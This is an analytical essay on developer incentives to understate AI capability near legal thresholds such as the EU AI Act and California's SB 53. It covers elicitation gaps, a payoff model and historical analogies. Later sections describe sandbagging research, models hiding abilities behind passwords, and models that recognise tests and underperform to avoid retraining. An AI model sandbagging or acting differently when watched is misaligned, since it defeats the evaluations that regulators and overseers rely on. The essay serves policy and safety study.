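# Developer incentives to understate AI capability near regulatory thresholds

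## Capability limits and who measures them

An AI company wants to release a new model and runs the pre-release test itself. The model scores 48, and a score of 50 would bring new legal duties. The 48 may be correct, but the model might have reached 55 with better prompts or more attempts, and nobody outside the company can tell from the number alone.

Since 2023, several AI developers, and then the European Union and three US states, have adopted rules that impose duties once a model reaches a set level of capability or training compute. In most cases the developer measures its own model and reports the result. A developer that would rather avoid the duties therefore has a conflict of interest, because it may prefer a result just below the threshold to one just above. Any report of capability or compute below the true figure is an understatement, whether it is deliberate, careless or an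 honest mistake.

### Limits on compute and limits on performance

A threshold is a level of capability or training compute at which legal or self-imposed duties begin. In the example, the threshold is 50, and a company that takes on the duties may still release a model that scores 51. Under a capability cap, which is stricter, the model may not exceed a stated level of measured performance, at least until some condition is met. If the company had to stop at 50 until an outside body approved its security, 50 would be a cap.

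A capability evaluation is a test meant to show what a model can do. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes such tests from "alignment evaluations", which look at whether a model tends to use its abilities harmfully. A model might be able to write working attack code yet refuse nearly every request for it, so the two kinds of test can give very different results for the same model. Thresholds mostly concern capability. To bring out a model's capabilities, testers try different prompts, give the model tools, allow repeated attempts or train it further on the task. This work is called elicitation. If testers do too little of it, which is called under-elicitation, the score understates what the model can do.

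Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models?* notes that compute is the most common way for laws to define the most advanced, or "frontier", models. Compute is an input, and it has practical advantages as a legal threshold. A developer can estimate it before training starts, the figure does not depend on how hard anyone tries to measure it, and an inspector could recalculate it from the developer's records.

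Compute is only a proxy for the capability that regulators care about. Better training methods can produce a more capable model from the same number of operations, so a fixed compute limit becomes a less accurate measure of capability as methods improve. A limit on performance avoids this problem but is much harder to verify.

A model's test score depends on the method used to elicit its performance, so the score is closer to a minimum than to a measurement of capability. The model's capability is the highest score it would get across all the methods that a capable user might try, but the developer sees only the scores from the methods it tried. A score of 48 shows that the model can reach about 48. To show that it cannot reach 50, the developer would have to rule out every better method, including methods that nobody has invented yet. Shevlane and colleagues point out that GPT-3, an early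 language model from OpenAI, had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step could raise its performance significantly. An inspector can verify a compute figure by checking the arithmetic, but verifying a low score requires getting access to the model and repeating the search for its best performance.

### The lines now in force

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses "systemic risk", if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *General FAQ* associates a hundredth of that amount, 10^23 FLOP, with models of about one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The legal text in the European Commission's *Article 51* also allows classification based on "indicators and benchmarks", and the Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold.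 *Recital 111*, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models, so the EU's performance standard rises as the leading models improve.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York and Illinois have also passed frontier AI laws. Developers must register in New York by 1 January 2027, and the Illinois law starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Congress had passed no comprehensive equivalent by September 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026).

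Developers have also set their own capability thresholds in safety frameworks, which are published policies that link capabilities to safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels. A model that reaches "High" needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and a model that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, so the Critical level works much like a cap. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for systems that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons.

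These company thresholds are described in words, not numbers, so somebody has to decide whether a set of test results fits the description. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it cannot yet specify in detail, in advance, which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold.

The state rules also depend on company rules. SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework that describes how it defines and assesses its own capability thresholds. Whether these duties apply depends on the company's compute and revenue, but the company writes the capability thresholds and does the testing.

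### From training run to legal status

Before a model's legal position is settled, the developer trains it, counts the compute, tests it, judges the result and releases it.

The developer alone decides how large a training run to start and when to stop it. Outsiders usually see nothing at this stage. The European Commission is a partial exception, since a provider must notify it within two weeks of reaching the compute threshold or of learning that a model will reach it. The notification can therefore be due well before training ends. In California, a company counts as a frontier developer as soon as it starts a run that it intends to take past 10^26 operations, but it doesn't have to publish a transparency report on the model until deployment.

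Developers also count their own compute, and the rules on what belongs in the total leave them some choice. The public may get a figure if the company publishes one. European officials can get more, because providers must keep technical documentation that covers computational resources and energy consumption, and must give it on request to the AI Office, the Commission's body for enforcing these rules. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes the office's first formal requests, which it sent on 24 August 2026 with additional questions for providers of systemic-risk models. California's law directs the state's Department of Technology to consider, when it recommends changes to the definitions, whether parties other than the developer could verify that a model is covered. Its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027.

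Developers have the most discretion in testing, where they choose the tests, the version of the model, the tools, the number of attempts and when to stop. There is a good reason for developers to do this work. Shevlane and colleagues argued that nothing can replace internal evaluation, because a company's own researchers know the model's design and have deeper access than an outsider gets through a public interface. They also wanted outside researchers and independent auditors to test models. Outsiders mostly see the system card, the developer's published report on a model's tests and safeguards, though some independent testers get access before release. The Commission has also been able to evaluate models itself since 2 August 2026, but Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that its evaluation unit had only 36 staff at the time.

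After testing, OpenAI and Anthropic each decide what their own results mean. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations, and the company's leadership makes the final decision, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research applies "if we determine" that its models could replace its entire research and engineering staff at competitive cost, or that AI progress has sped up dramatically for reasons likely tied to such automation. Outsiders can read the conclusion and whatever reasoning the company publishes. Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a risk report only if the model is "highly capable", which is a very high bar, and the report is significantly redacted, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The policy also recommends that third parties eventually decide,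 for the whole industry, which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough.

Companies sometimes reach conclusions about their own models that are inconvenient for them. In August 2026 OpenAI concluded from its own tests and expert assessments that it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity for Astra, a model it had not yet released. It announced this in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

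Test results can affect a model's classification in the EU but not in California. In the EU, a provider whose model has passed 10^25 FLOP may use low scores to argue that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. If the Commission, which makes the final decision, accepts the argument, the extra duties no longer apply. Under California's SB 53, a model above 10^26 operations remains a frontier model however badly it performs, and a low score affects only which safeguards the developer's own framework requires.

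Release is the last step, and the developer chooses the model's release date and name. When duties attach to a release depends on the wording of each rule. A large developer in California must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the extent of third-party involvement by the day it deploys the model. It may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but must keep the unredacted information for five years. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can restrict a model's access to the European market. Most outside researchers can first try the model at release. They can then show that a published score was too low, but the version they can use normally refuses dangerous requests, and the company has already acted on its own result by then.

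### Four sources of a low result

Suppose the model in the opening example can pass the threshold. Its developer could still have arrived at 48 in several ways.

Honest error includes bad luck. If a test has 100 questions and the model has an independent 52 per cent chance of answering each one correctly, it will score below 50 in about 31 per cent of runs. A careful developer could also miss an elicitation technique that nobody has discovered yet, as happened with step-by-step prompting and GPT-3. Shevlane and colleagues suggest that a model might behave differently when it recognises a test. Strategic underperformance on an evaluation is called sandbagging, whether the developer arranges it or the model does it unprompted. A developer who looked properly and did not know the model was sandbagging would still have made an honest mistake.

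Lack of effort is different because the developer knew of a better method and could have used it. The developer might allow one attempt per question where a real user would make ten, or skip tools that the finished product will include. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, including step-by-step reasoning and "best-of-N", in which the model makes several attempts and testers keep the best. The company considered the risk of substantial under-elicitation low and said it had begun to track such gaps. The disclosure does not establish why the techniques were missing, and an oversight would look the same as a decision to save time.

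In motivated judgement, people believe what they report, but wanting a certain answer has influenced how they reached it. For example, they might mark five half-right answers all wrong, or dismiss an unusually high run as a fluke but accept an unusually low one without checking it. Vaguer thresholds leave more room for this. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of its AI research thresholds, but wrote that ruling the threshold out took assessments "more subjective than we would like". That is evidence that the decision left room for judgement, but not that anyone's judgement was biased.

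Deception requires a developer to know that the model can do better and to hide it, but the developer can do this without publishing a false number. A company with the 52 per cent model could run the test three times and publish only the lowest score, which would fall below 50 per cent about 67 per cent of the time. A more elaborate method would be to train the model specifically to do well on safety tests. Shevlane and colleagues compared this to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the carmaker fitted diesel cars with software that reduced emissions during official tests. They were warning of a risk and did not accuse any AI developer of having done this.

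Honest error, motivated judgement, lack of effort and deception can all lead a developer to publish the same figure of 48, but the law may treat them differently. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. The exception covers a reasonable honest error but not deception. Motivated judgement and lack of effort are harder to place, because a developer can sincerely believe a conclusion that it had no reasonable basis for. To tell which of the four occurred, an investigator would need the discarded runs, the marking decisions and the internal messages about when to stop testing, all of which the developer holds.

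## Why a lower score can pay

The developer in the opening example gains from reporting 48 only if the duties at 50 would cost more than it risks by understating. A simple model with four quantities makes the comparison. L is the cost of crossing the threshold, which includes a delayed release, extra safeguards and lost sales. If the developer understates, someone catches it with probability p. It then pays a fine, F, and suffers other losses, K, such as lawsuits and departing customers. Understatement pays when

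L > p(F + K)

The right-hand side is the developer's average loss from understating. The model assumes the developer cares only about money and knows all four figures. No real company fits that description, but the inequality shows which quantities a regulator would have to change.

The cost of crossing a regulatory threshold matters even to a developer that would never lie. Suppose the threshold is a score of 50, another week of elicitation has a 20 per cent chance of lifting the score past it, and crossing would cost $200 million. The extra week then has an expected cost of $40 million, plus staff time. The developer can avoid that cost without making a false statement by ending the tests early.

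### A worked example

This example uses illustrative values of $200 million for L and 0.5 for p. For F, it uses the actual maximum fine under California's SB 53, which is $1 million per violation. The fine depends on the severity of the violation, and violations include making a prohibited false statement and failing to follow one's own safety framework (Morrison Foerster, 2025).

The average fine is then $500,000, or 0.25% of what the developer saves. The fine alone would deter only a developer whose L was below $500,000. Ten separate violations, each with the maximum fine, would raise the average to $5 million. Understatement would stop paying only if K reached $399 million, which is $200 million divided by 0.5, minus the $1 million fine.

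An earlier version of the bill set a maximum fine of $10 million, which lawmakers later reduced, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The higher fine would have made little difference in this example. The table shows how large K must be to deter a developer with an L of $200 million.

| Probability of detection (p) | K needed with a $1 million fine | K needed with a $10 million fine |
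|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $1,999 million | $1,990 million |
| 0.25 | $799 million | $790 million |
| 0.5 | $399 million | $390 million |
| 0.9 | $221 million | $212 million |

Raising p from 0.1 to 0.5 reduces the K needed by $1.6 billion, while the tenfold higher fine reduces it by $9 million. Fines on this scale therefore matter much less than detection and the losses that follow it, although the EU's maximum fines are far higher than California's. K also includes the cost of any avoided duties that the developer has to carry out once it is caught. Even if those duties cost the full $200 million, the developer's other losses would have to reach $199 million.

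A developer can sometimes avoid duties lawfully, so L is at most the cost of the cheapest lawful alternative. For example, SB 53 lets a large developer change its own safety framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, according to AGORA's copy of the law. If criticism of the change would cost the company $30 million, the company has no financial reason to risk more than that on a false result.

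### Just above the threshold

A threshold is all or nothing, so a developer that reports 49 avoids the same duties whether the true figure is 51 or 70, but the larger understatement is much more likely to be detected. On the 100-question test described earlier, one low result from the 52 per cent model would not be surprising. A model with a 60 per cent chance on each question scores below 50 in only about 1.7 per cent of runs. Its developer would need about 60 runs, on average, to get one such score by luck, and an outsider who repeated the test would almost certainly get a higher one.

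So p rises with the size of the understatement. K probably rises too, because customers and courts are less likely to accept a large gap as an honest mistake. Suppose K is $300 million. If p is 0.1 for a model just above the threshold, understating its capability gains the developer about $170 million on average. If p is 0.9 for a model far above the threshold, the developer loses about $71 million on average. A developer whose model is truly below the threshold has nothing to gain. The incentive is strongest just above the threshold, which is also where an honest test is most likely to give the wrong answer.

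L may also be larger for a more capable model, since delaying it loses more sales. That would move the peak somewhat higher, but customers would notice sooner that the model was better than its reported score.

Competition increases L. Suppose that the $200 million consists of $50 million for safeguards and $150 million in sales lost during a two-month delay. If a rival launches a similar model during the delay and permanently wins customers worth another $100 million, L rises to $300 million. With p at 0.5 and a $1 million fine, the K needed rises from $399 million to $599 million. The company also has to guess whether its rivals measure their models honestly. If it thinks they don't, it will expect to be the only one delayed.

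### When developers want high scores

On ordinary benchmarks, developers have an incentive to overstate capability, because a high score helps to sell the model. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang et al., 2026) analyses this as a game between an evaluator and a better-informed developer. The evaluator wants models that do well on every task that matters to society but knows only some of those tasks. The developer may know of others, and it wants the highest published score.

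If the evaluator announces a fixed set of tasks, the developer trains for those tasks and has no reason to work on the rest. Truong and colleagues prove that no fixed set that leaves out some tasks can guarantee the best result for society. They then consider an evaluator that picks one of its tasks at random after the developer has finished the model. The developer's best strategy in this case is to do well on every task it thinks might come up. If the developer's beliefs about the test match the tasks' real importance, the result is the best possible for society, and the potential loss grows as the two diverge.

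Random selection becomes less effective with repetition, because the developer learns from each round what the evaluator tends to ask. After t rounds of k tasks each, the upper bound on society's loss is proportional to kt/(kt + N), where N is the number of tasks that exist. Using fewer tasks per round slows the developer's learning but makes each score noisier. The evaluator therefore has to keep finding and adding tasks that its tests have missed. In simulations based on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, the loss kept growing when the evaluator did not do this, but rose and then fell when it did.

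At a threshold, the developer may want a low score on one dangerous skill and high scores on everything else. *AI Sandbagging* shows that this is technically possible. The researchers prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, two older models, to do worse on tests of dangerous capabilities while still performing as well on tests of harmless ones. They also trained models to hide particular abilities unless the user gave a password, and could make models aim for a chosen score. They did this to study the risk, and their results are not evidence that any company has done it to a product.

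Truong and colleagues model only developers that want high scores, but part of their reasoning also applies to developers that want low ones. A developer that cannot predict the questions would have to weaken its model across a wide area to be sure of a low score, and that would damage the product. But secret questions don't help against under-elicitation if the developer still runs the test and decides how hard to try. Comparing the developer's effort on different tests would be a better check. If it gave its model ten attempts per problem on a coding benchmark it advertised but only one on a hacking test, it should have to explain the difference.

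### French firms with 49 employees

For many years, French companies that reached 50 employees had to set up a works council, a health and safety committee and a profit-sharing plan, among other duties. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) studied the effect in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, using tax records from 1995 to 2007 that covered about 2.2 million firms a year. Their main analysis, which was limited to manufacturers, found far more firms with 49 employees than with 50. About 12 per cent of firms with 49 employees stayed at exactly that size for two years running, against 4 per cent at 47 and 2 per cent at 52.

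They estimated from the shape of the distribution that the duties cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3 per cent tax on labour. In their model, firms that would otherwise have had between 50 and about 58 employees stay at 49, while larger firms accept the duties. We would expect this pattern if the incentive to stay below a threshold is strongest for firms that would otherwise be just above it.

Garicano and colleagues thought most of these firms really had stayed small. They doubted misreporting was common, because employers who lied to the authorities risked large fines and prison, and France had about one inspector for every 100 firms with ten or more employees. Firms just under the threshold also had longer working hours and invested more per worker, as expected if they were avoiding new hires. Some owners might have split a company into smaller subsidiaries, but the drop at 50 also appeared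 among stand-alone firms, so splitting could not explain all of it.

Later research pointed to false reporting. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, recounted each firm's staff from payroll records, using the tax forms' definition of size. Employers have little room to manipulate payroll data because errors can bring heavy fines. The spike at 49 employees disappeared in the recounted figures.

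The share of firms that declared fewer employees than their payroll records showed jumped from about 50 per cent to about 70 per cent at the 50-employee threshold. Many firms well below it also declared too few, presumably through carelessness or rough counting, so only the jump suggests strategy. The size of the errors is stronger evidence, because careless counting would not so often produce a total of exactly 49. Firms with 50 employees became more likely to leave out exactly one, firms with 51 to leave out two, and so on.

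The false figures also seem to have helped firms avoid works councils. The share of firms with a works council, or trying to organise an election for one, rose from about 25 to 60 per cent once the declared size passed 49. Askenazy and colleagues suggest that unions and employees relied on the declared number because they had no access to a better one. The longer working paper, *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* (Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu, 2022), describes the penalties for false declarations as "in practice non-existent", so F in the payoff model was close to zero.

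The payroll study is the stronger evidence on misreporting because it compares two counts of the same firms under one definition. Some firms may still have limited their hiring, since Garicano and colleagues also found a drop at 50 employees in a headcount based on payroll data, though it was less clear.

The French case resembles AI regulation in that companies reported a number about themselves, the number triggered duties, and outsiders had trouble checking it. The parallel is weaker for capability than for training compute, where a developer's computing records could serve the same purpose as the payroll data. The French researchers could compare thousands of firms, whereas only a few companies train the most advanced models, and two or three scores just below a threshold could easily be due to chance. A well-known AI company also probably has more to lose from exposure than a French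 manufacturer with 52 employees, so the French rates of misreporting are weak evidence of how often AI developers would do the same.

### Volkswagen's emissions tests

Carmakers in the United States certify to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that their own vehicles meet emissions standards, as the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* explains. But Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles from model years 2009 to 2016 with software that turned the full emissions controls on only when it detected a test, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. In normal driving, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides.

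Outsiders provided the first evidence. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, found high emissions from Volkswagen diesels on the road, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*. Regulators then investigated and discovered the software. In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil payments, on top of an earlier, separate settlement worth several billion dollars.

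Volkswagen's criminal and civil payments alone come to about $7,300 per vehicle. A developer that could save $200 million by understating capability, but faced a $4.3 billion penalty if caught, would expect to profit only if it put the chance of detection below about 5 per cent. Volkswagen still cheated, perhaps because its managers thought detection very unlikely, expected a much smaller penalty or never made the calculation. A large penalty deters a company only if the people who make the decision expect it.

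The Volkswagen case resembles AI in that the company certified its own product and the product behaved differently under test. But nitrogen oxides are a physical quantity, and the researchers could measure them on cars that anyone could buy. Outsiders may be unable to repeat an AI developer's measurement because the public version of the model refuses some requests. Volkswagen also hid a fault that few buyers would have noticed, whereas an AI developer would have to hide from the regulator an ability that it may want to advertise to customers.

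### Reasons to report a high score

Investors and customers pay for capability, so understatement can cost a developer sales. A company that promotes its model as an excellent programmer would have trouble convincing anyone that the same model is bad at finding security flaws. But a low score would cost the developer little business if it measured a skill that few customers want, such as help with making a biological weapon.

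Employees can make detection more likely. SB 53 prohibits developers from stopping covered employees who want to disclose a violation or a danger to public safety, as ZwillGen notes. According to Morrison Foerster, employees who assess the risks of critical safety incidents must receive notice of their rights. These employees are well placed to know about a manipulated test. If ten employees know about it and each has an independent 7 per cent chance of speaking out, the chance that at least one does is about 52 per cent. In reality their decisions are not independent, because colleagues influence one another and many own shares in the company. Under-elicitation can also happen without anyone keeping a secret, because everyone involved may believe the testing was good enough.

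An incident could expose a false report. If a model helps cause harm that its developer said it could not cause, investigators and courts will want to see the original tests. SB 53 sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Lawsuits after a disaster on that scale could easily bring K above the $399 million in the example. But such incidents are rare, and one might come years after the managers responsible have left, so this threat may have little influence on next month's release decision.

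A developer can also gain from calling its own model dangerous, because a dangerous model sounds like a powerful one. OpenAI's warning about Astra is an example. Pausing internal work on the model was a real setback, but potential customers also learned that the company had an exceptionally capable model. OpenAI's conduct is consistent with honest caution, marketing or both. A company that has already built the necessary safeguards has a low L and may lose almost nothing by declaring that a model has crossed the threshold.

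Anthropic has supported a lower compute threshold, and OpenAI has asked for a stronger law. These positions are hard to explain by a wish to avoid regulation alone, although large companies can benefit from rules that burden smaller rivals more.

These incentives protect best against outright deception about skills customers use every day, and much less against weak testing of a dangerous skill that hardly anyone outside the company can check.

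As of early December 2026, no public evidence establishes that an AI developer has deliberately understated a model's capability or training compute to stay below a threshold. Anthropic's 2024 disclosure about missing elicitation techniques was voluntary and concerned a gap in effort. The lack of a proven case is only weak evidence that deliberate understatement is uncommon, because such understatement would be hard to detect. Volkswagen's software was in cars from model year 2009, but independent researchers did not raise the alarm until 2014.

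## How limited testing effort lowers a score

A score of 48 is only a lower bound on the model's capability until the developer shows that more effort would not have raised it. The developer could show this by doubling the model's time limit, or by asking a second team to try other methods, and finding that the score does not rise.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describes any one-time elicitation of a model's capabilities as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", in a passage reproduced in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists the intention not to underestimate capabilities among the elements that company policies share.

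*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, cites research in which better elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. On those figures, a well-elicited model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU's compute threshold, might perform like a barely elicited model trained with 4.5 × 10^25 to 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP.

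### Prompts, tools and agent software

A prompt can tell a model to plan before it acts, check its work or answer in a certain form. Small mistakes in a prompt can lower a score a lot. If the marking software accepts only a bare number and the model writes a sentence, a correct answer scores zero. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) lists wrongly formatted answers, giving up too early and missing tools among the problems that lower companies' results but that users could fix.

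A model with a command line can run the program it writes, read the error message and try again, while a model without tools has to get the program right without running it. The software that connects a model to its tools, often called a scaffold, also affects the score. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so on a long task the scaffold has to summarise the earlier steps. Otherwise the attempt ends when the text reaches that limit, even if the model was making progress.

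Two teams can get very different scores from the same model. According to Stein-Perlman, Anthropic got 0.21 from Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 from the newer Sonnet 3.7 on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. METR had already got 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6. The gap between the teams was ten times the gap Anthropic measured between the models. Anthropic said its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, so differences in the set-up other than effort may explain some of the gap between the teams. But *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites a similar pattern in METR's earlier work on agent tasks, where better elicitation made much more difference than a newer version of the model.

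### Ten attempts instead of one

Suppose a model solves a hacking task on 10 per cent of attempts and the developer's threshold is a 50 per cent success rate. The model is far below the threshold if it gets only one attempt. If it gets ten independent attempts, the chance that all of them fail is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent. The model therefore succeeds at least once about 65 per cent of the time, which puts it above the threshold.

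| Attempts allowed | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 3 | 27% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 7 | 52% |
| 10 | 65% |

Whether it is fair to allow a model ten attempts depends on the task. A hacker trying ten ways into a network needs only one to work and will know at once which one did, but a beginner who asks ten times for a laboratory procedure may be unable to tell which answer is right.

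The calculation also assumes that the model has the same 10 per cent chance on every task and every attempt. If a model always solves ten tasks out of a hundred and never solves the other ninety, it scores 10 per cent however many attempts it gets. Testers can tell which case applies only by running the extra attempts.

Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, according to Stein-Perlman. When it recalculated with several attempts per task, the score rose to about 0.72. In mid-2025 OpenAI and Anthropic were still counting a single attempt on such tests, although Anthropic had earlier planned to allow ten. A developer should set the number of attempts before testing starts, because otherwise it can choose a number that keeps the score below the threshold.

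### Computing time per task

Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and testers usually cap the number of tokens a model may use on a task. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured how those caps affect scores. In their main experiment, the AISI-led team ran six models on five benchmarks with caps of 5 to 30 million tokens. Each model tried every task ten times and could keep submitting new answers within each try. In half of the tries, it received feedback on whether each answer was correct.

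The gains differed widely between benchmarks. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, raising the cap from the usual 1 million tokens to 10 million added about 12 percentage points on average, though the test had only 12 problems and the gain varied a lot between models. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, which covers expert knowledge in many fields, also rose about 12 points when the cap went from 64,000 tokens to 5 million. Scores on two software engineering benchmarks rose about 1 point or less, but their usual caps were already in the millions. Scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, barely changed even though its usual cap is only 16,000 tokens.

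Hacking tests seem especially sensitive to the cap. McFadyen and colleagues also used AISI's data on ten models that had attempted short hacking challenges, and all ten were still improving at 50 million tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the security company Irregular, found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30 per cent with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. If the threshold were 20 per cent, the model would score below it with 8 million tokens (about 16 per cent) and above it with 16 million (about 21 per cent).

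A low token cap cuts off the longest tasks first, which are often the ones that matter most for safety. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates how long a hacking task can be, in human working time, before a model's success rate falls below 80 per cent. For one recent model, that length was about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens and about 4 hours with 50 million. AISI also runs a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens.

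Newer models tend to gain more from a large budget than older ones. A developer that reuses last year's settings, perhaps to compare results fairly, may therefore under-elicit this year's model without meaning to.

Larger budgets do not always help. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that a substantially larger budget barely improved one model's results on Cybench, a hacking benchmark. On tasks the tested models could solve, nearly all successes came within 2.5 million tokens, so a cap of 5 million added almost nothing. Extra time cannot help a model that lacks the skill or has made a mistake it cannot recover from. How testers divide the budget also matters. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten short ones using the same total number of tokens. The ten short attempts raised the average success rate on Humanity's Last Exam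 from 42 to 61 per cent, but three of the newer models did worse on FrontierMath with short attempts than with one long one.

More computing sometimes raises a model's score and sometimes doesn't, so a developer has to try it to find out. McFadyen and colleagues treated a score as having levelled off if it was rising by less than 1 percentage point for each tenfold increase in tokens. A developer could use the same rule to decide when to stop adding tokens, although a poor scaffold can also make a score level off.

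Cost would be a weak reason to stop earlier. AISI's runs with 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average. At that price, a developer could run 100 tasks ten times each for about $10,000, compared with the $200 million that crossing the threshold cost in the earlier example. The gap is enormous, even though more expensive models, harder tasks and staff time would add to the cost of testing.

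### Refusals, further training and tester skill

Safeguards can also lower a capability score. If a model refuses half of the questions in a test and gets 60 per cent of the others right, it scores 30 per cent. Its ability is probably closer to 60 per cent, and a user who gets round the refusals will have access to that ability. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that companies should test models both before and after adding safeguards, because only the earlier test shows what could happen if the safeguards fail.

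Refusals may hide more capability in larger models. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) compared openly available Llama and Qwen models with and without their safeguards and found that the gap in dangerous capability widened with model size. It estimated that capability indirectly, by multiplying a model's willingness to answer dangerous questions by its score on harmless ones, and it covered only these two model families.

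OpenAI's framework calls for testing a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best scaffolds available. Using this helpful-only version solves most of the problem, but some abilities may not appear until testers fine-tune the model, which means training it further on similar tasks. Fine-tuning matters most when the developer plans to publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who downloads them can fine-tune it too. OpenAI's framework mentions fine-tuning for this case. A developer that keeps the weights private has a better reason to skip it, as long as nobody steals them.

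Good elicitation also takes practice. AISI describes it as "part science, part craft" and gives its testers a checklist that covers fixing obvious failures and trying every prompting technique that might help. Its researchers also share the methods that didn't work so colleagues don't repeat them. A company could follow its own test protocol exactly and still get a low score because it assigned inexperienced staff or allowed only a few days for the work.

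Testers also need the right version of the model, since training often continues while they work. AISI tested two versions of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and the later one was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks. Testing only the earlier version would have missed this. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which reviewed Anthropic's disclosures, reports that Anthropic ran its final rounds of safety tests on the version it released.

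### Models that recognise a test

A model may score lower because it recognises that it is being tested. Suppose testers give a model an artificial-looking exercise about attacking a power station. The model identifies the exercise as a safety test and answers vaguely, because its developer trained it to be careful with dangerous requests. Its score then understates its capability, even though nobody at the company wanted that. A model might also deliberately underperform if it expects a high score to lead to restrictions or retraining.

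*AI Sandbagging* showed that people can make models selectively score low. It is less clear how often models do so unprompted. In a review of its tests up to 2025, AISI reported that some models could sandbag when told to, but that there was no evidence yet that they did so spontaneously.

Models' awareness of tests seems to be growing. In *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI*, Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues at Amazon (2026) gave 11 models more than 1,000 scenarios designed to reveal deception, gaming of tests and similar behaviour. They detected such behaviour in 14 to 73 per cent of cases, depending on the model, and much less often in newer generations. They suggest that newer models may increasingly recognise tests and adapt to them, though these models may also simply behave better. The study measured behaviour, not capability, so it is only indirect evidence that awareness lowers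 capability scores.

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an analysis by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, suggests two warning signs testers can look for: a model falls below the trend set by earlier models, or it fails easy questions while solving hard ones. Neither check is reliable for skills that improve unpredictably. Redwood judged the models available at the time incapable of carefully targeted sandbagging, but developers must reassess this for each new generation.

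### When a low score is reassuring

A developer that reports a score below the threshold usually wants to support the broader claim that nobody could use the model to cause the harm in question. That claim rests on several assumptions. The developer must have thought of all the serious ways the model could cause the harm. The test must cover a step that an attacker cannot skip, because a model that fails at an unnecessary step could still be used to cause the harm. And the testers must have come close to the model's best performance.

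Experts in weapons or hacking can often judge which steps a human attacker would need. They find this much harder to judge for an AI system acting on its own, because it might take a route no human would think of.

According to Redwood Research, the assumption about elicitation depends, for misuse by people, on whether the testers are more capable than the attackers they stand in for. A team of 100 full-time contractors is probably larger and more skilled than any likely group of lone terrorists. But it cannot match everyone who will ever work on an openly available model, so its result is valid only for the methods available at the time. The developer can retest as methods improve and respond to the results, but only while the model stays on its own servers.

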